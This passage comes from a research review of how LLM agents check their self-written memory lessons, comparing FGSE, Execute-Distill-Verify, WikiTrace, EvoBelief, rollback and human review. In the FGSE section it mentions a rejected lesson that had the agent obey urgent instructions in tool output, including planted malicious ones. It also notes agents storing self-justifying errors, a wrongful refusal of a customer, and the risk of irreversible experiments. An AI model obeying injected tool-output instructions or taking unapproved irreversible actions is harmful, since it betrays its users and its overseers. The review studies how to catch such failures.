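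| Version | WebArena | AppWorld | Harmful share of stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| No regression cases | 38.2% | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| No counterexample cases | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| Language model as judge instead of verifiers | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| Free-form lessons instead of four parts | 35.6% | 72.9% | 11.3% |

Leaving out the counterexamples roughly tripled the share of harmful lessons but lowered success by only 2 to 3 points.

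In one example, an agent learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The lesson failed 3 of 16 counterexamples because the agent also applied it when users wanted to add a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. After FGSE limited the lesson to changing the time of a single matching event, it failed none and kept 7.6 points of its original 10.4-point gain. Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It sped up some target tasks but failed 5 of 16 counterexamples, several of which contained planted malicious instructions, and FGSE rejected it.

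This testing takes many runs. FGSE proposes up to three lessons per task, and testing each lesson on 40 cases, once with it and once without, could add 240 runs for a single task. Choosing the cases well reduces the number of runs needed. When testing was limited to eight cases, targeted cases exposed about twice as many bad lessons as random ones. The runs also need a simulator, because the airline can't test on its customers' bookings.

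Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The lessons that FGSE stored in one experiment had failed an average of 1.3% of their counterexamples, although the default settings should reject a lesson after a single failure. The experiments also used fewer model calls (about 555,000) than verifier calls (841,000), although an agent normally needs several model calls per run. The case for testing counterexamples doesn't depend on these figures, but the exact rates deserve some caution.

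### Reviewing a lesson when there is no verifier

Often no program can score the test cases. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) replace the verifier with a review by several models to prevent what they call the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes a mistake, justifies it, and stores the justification as advice. In their example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which a policy forbids. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it performed the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try the certificate again.

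In Execute-Distill-Verify, two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four runs and proposes lessons. The first two models then review all four runs and the task's rules, and vote separately on each lesson. A lesson enters the memory only if both approve. Nobody supplies the correct answers, and the two voting models don't run the task again.

Human annotators who didn't know which method produced each lesson checked lessons from an online shop for the trap. They found it in 22% of the lessons an agent wrote from a single run, 11% of those from a ReasoningBank variant that compares four runs, and 5% of those from Execute-Distill-Verify. The number of lessons isn't reported, so the precision of these percentages is unknown.

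A separate test on one fixed pool of proposed lessons shows what the vote contributes. Human labels marked 80% of the pool as correct.

| Who must approve | Share stored | Correct among those stored | Wrong lessons rejected | Correct lessons lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 80.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reviewer A | 80.0% | 90.0% | 60% | 10% |
| Reviewer B | 76.8% | 91.7% | 68% | 12% |
| Both | 68.0% | 96.5% | 88% | 18% |

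One reviewer missed 40% of the wrong lessons, the other missed 32%, and both missed the same lesson 12% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, that last figure would be 12.8%, so using different models seems to have worked as intended. Two reviewers with the same misconception would miss the same lessons more often. The sample may be small, though, since the percentages would fit a pool of only 25 wrong lessons, three of which got past both reviewers.

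Zhu and colleagues also measured how false lessons affect the agent's success rate. They selected shop tasks for which the agent retrieved a lesson that annotators had confirmed was false, and did 60 runs per condition. The agent succeeded in 40% of runs with the false lesson, 55% without it and 65% with a corrected version. If the runs were independent, the gain from deleting the lesson could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.10), but the gain from correcting it probably isn't.

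The effect is smaller over whole benchmarks. Adding the vote raised success in the shop from 87.1% to 88.6%, or fewer than two of its 114 tasks. The vote added only about 6% to the tokens needed to build the memory, but the complete method used 85% more tokens than writing lessons from single runs. It averaged 85.1% success on τ²-bench tasks not used to build the memory, compared with 76.4% for an agent without memory and 81.1% for the ReasoningBank variant.

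### Checking a lesson against the run it came from

Even an accurate lesson can mislead an agent that applies it in the wrong situation. Lee and colleagues looked at 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run, found where the two diverged, and assigned a cause.

| Cause of the failure | Runs | Share |
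|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong item | 70 | 20% |
| It applied a sound item outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| It misused a sound item that did apply | 45 | 13% |
| It followed a sound item when the memory held a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to the memory | 171 | 48% |

Just over half of the failures (52%) therefore traced to something in the memory. Removing every wrong item would have prevented at most a fifth of them, since the agent might still have failed for another reason. Wrong items accounted for 31% of the failures with ExpeL, which repeatedly edits a list of rules, but only 3% with Agent Workflow Memory. The labels rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may not be what caused its choice.

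One incorrect ExpeL rule concerned the ALFWorld task of looking at an object under a desk lamp. The rule treated the task as complete once the lamp was on and the object was beside it, but the agent must be holding the object. An agent following the rule switched on the lamp next to a vase and stopped, leaving the task unfinished. In one of the runs used to derive the rule, the lamp was on and a pencil lay beside it, but the task continued for several turns until the agent picked up the pencil.

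WikiTrace, which Lee and colleagues published in November 2026, stores each past run unchanged, along with a summary of why the run succeeded or failed and up to three short lessons. Every lesson links to its summary and its run, so the evidence for it remains available. WikiTrace never merges or rewrites lessons, which avoids the decay that repeated rewriting causes but leaves some duplicates and contradictions.

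At the start of a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and the names of the three most similar past runs. The agent is prompted to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run, and to look again whenever an action fails. The stored runs are ordinary files that the agent can search.

The experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight task sets from five benchmarks, with three trials that each built a new memory. In one condition, the agent received the same lessons without the links. Regression is again the share of previously solved tasks that the agent now fails.

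| Condition | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (plain rerun) |
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the lessons themselves, and the links added 3.2 points. That gain is not much larger than the variation between trials, but WikiTrace scored higher than the unlinked lessons on all eight sets of tasks. With a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, it scored 1.8 points higher on three sets. Wrong or misapplied lessons caused 13 failures with WikiTrace and 26 with the unlinked lessons.

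The links may not explain all of the improvement, because the agent with unlinked lessons also wasn't told to question them. In three text-based benchmarks, WikiTrace did better than the unlinked lessons even in runs where the agent never opened a source, and in those runs the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Being told to doubt a lesson may have made the agent more selective, and similar instructions helped in the experiments on repeated rewriting.

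Opening the sources probably helped as well. The agent opened them in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones, and what it found changed its plan in 43% of those runs. The advantage over unlinked lessons was 10.4 points when the agent opened a source after running into a problem or doubting a lesson, but 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. The agent chose when to open a source, so these groups of runs may differ in other ways.

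WikiTrace costs 1.17 times as much per task as the same lessons without links. It also puts every lesson into the first message, which is manageable with lessons from about 50 runs, but an airline with thousands of conversations a day would need a way to search its lessons. Links can't resolve questions left open in the original run. If the agent refused a customer and nobody checked whether the refusal was right, an agent that rereads the conversation may repeat the mistake.

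### Withdrawing lessons that stop being true

An old run can't show that the environment has changed since. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that withdraws rules when new observations contradict them. Each rule has the form "if condition *C* holds and the agent does *A*, then *Y* happens", so every use of the rule also tests it.

A new rule doesn't influence the agent's choices until observations from at least two episodes and two different objects support it. At least one of those observations must be independent of any decision the rule affected. A success the agent achieves by following the rule doesn't count as new support. These conditions guard against the kind of shared assumption that led to IBM's false guideline about page limits.

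When a counterexample to a rule appears, EvoBelief first narrows the rule to the situations that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, EvoBelief demotes the rule. A demoted rule no longer affects decisions, but EvoBelief keeps its record so that later observations can restore it. EvoBelief retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

Wang and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a simulated pair of rooms in which the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box. After 20 of the 40 episodes, they changed which key opened the door without telling the agent. The table shows the success rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 before and after the switch. WorldEvolver is a rival system that also learns from failed predictions.

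| Task | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box lifts only with the door shut and empty hands | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| The door needs a second, empty-handed push | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |
| Easier control task | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |

EvoBelief's agent recovered each time. In the first task it did better after the switch, probably because it spent many early episodes learning how the rooms worked. The first two rows come from layouts the researchers had used during development. On new layouts of those two tasks, the agent solved 70% of episodes, compared with 1% without learned rules.

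The agent needed to experiment to achieve this. When the researchers switched off deliberate experiments, it did no better than an agent without learned rules. In a harder environment where the agent had to discover scientific laws, they set aside up to 208 of its 320 actions for experiments. Few businesses could devote that large a share of actions to experiments, and some experiments would be unacceptable. For example, an airline can't cancel a passenger's ticket to find out whether the rule still holds. Wang and colleagues suggest explicit risk limits or human approval for tests that are costly or irreversible. They also note that an environment with random failures would need statistical tests instead of simple counts.

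In MiniGrid, the agent can easily notice a change because the wrong key fails to open the door. It would see no such failure if the calendar renamed a field or the airline shortened its free cancellation period, so it would notice those changes only by checking the event saved in the calendar or the airline's current policy.

FGSE also monitors lessons after storing them. It keeps a running violation score *u* for each lesson and updates it after every use:

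new *u* = *ρu* + (1 − *ρ*)*V*

*V* is 1 if the expected effect failed to appear or the task's score was too low, and 0 otherwise. *ρ* sets how slowly old results lose influence. When *u* passes a limit, FGSE stops retrieving the lesson but keeps the lesson in an archive. Without this monitoring, the share of uses in which a lesson's prediction failed rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

#### Going back to an earlier version

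An agent's maintainer can also restore an older memory. MemSkill, for example, returns to its best earlier version when revisions make results worse. This suits memories that improve at first but decline with repeated rewriting. But the highest score may be partly luck, so the top versions are worth retesting on new tasks. Restoring an older memory also discards any good lessons the agent has added since. If the environment has changed, it can make results worse, because the older memory describes the old environment.

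#### Letting people decide

A company can also require a person to approve every change. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team did this for its coding agents. The team keeps the rules in a shared context file. If a reviewer corrects a mistake that could plausibly happen elsewhere, an engineer turns the correction into a rule. Every change to the file must be reviewed in a pull request, as code changes are. A rule can record its scope, its rationale and the comment that led to it.

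In four weeks the file grew from 5 to 18 rules. Of the 18, 7 came from human reviewers, 4 from automated review tools, 4 from the agents' own analysis, and 3 from failures in live systems. The team tracked nine kinds of mistake and saw none recur in 74 exposures, where one exposure is one later session for one kind of mistake. This is only weak evidence that the rules worked, because there was no comparison group and a session counted even if the agent had no chance to make the mistake.

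The review process did resolve one contradiction. One rule told agents to close every resource they had finished using, and another told them never to close a certain kind of network connection, which the surrounding software manages. The engineers narrowed the first rule. FGSE makes the same kind of repair automatically, but the engineers could settle this contradiction by looking up how the software behaves.

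Human approval doesn't guarantee accuracy either. One approved rule, as Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe it, treats the condition "not A, or not B, or not C" as always true and requires "not A, and not B, and not C" instead. This is wrong in general, because the original condition is false when A, B and C all hold. It is always true only if the three can't all hold at once, for example when each requires the same status field to have a different value. The reviewer may well have been looking at such a case. If so, the correction was right, but the written rule omits that it applies only to such cases.

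### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Verifier | Extra runs | What it stores | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSE | For every test case | Up to 80 per lesson | Solved tasks and test results | None |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | None | Four per task, plus the reviews | Approved lessons | None |
| WikiTrace | To label past runs as successes or failures | None, but each task costs more | Every run in full | None |
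| EvoBelief | Outcomes that the agent can observe | Spare actions for experiments | The evidence for each rule | To approve risky experiments |
| Rollback | A score for each version | Repeated tests of each version | Earlier versions | None |
| Human review | None | None | The history of each rule | Someone who knows the work |

The remedies can be combined. For example, WikiTrace's stored runs would give a human reviewer the evidence behind a lesson, and FGSE could draw its regression cases from the same runs. Companies without a good simulator for testing lessons before storing them will have to rely more on stored runs and human reviewers.

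If no verifier exists, the way to check a lesson depends on what kind of lesson it is. A lesson about a rule can be compared with the written rule. For example, "Basic economy tickets can't be cancelled" contradicts the airline's written policy, so a person or a model can reject it without running anything. The reviewers in Execute-Distill-Verify had the task's rules so that they could make this kind of comparison. The policy has to be current, and someone has to repeat the comparison whenever it changes.

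Some lessons are about how software behaves rather than about policy, such as the default number of results on a page. The agent can often check these safely by reading data without changing any, and it can repeat the check after each software update.

Lessons about what works best with customers are the hardest to check. For example, an airline's agent might store the advice to mention a voucher before refusing a cancellation. The airline cannot look up whether this is good advice, and one friendly conversation is very little evidence. It would need to test the agent with and without this advice on many customers and have someone judge the results. Until then, it can keep the conversations behind the lesson, mark the advice as untested, and make sure no write action depends on it.
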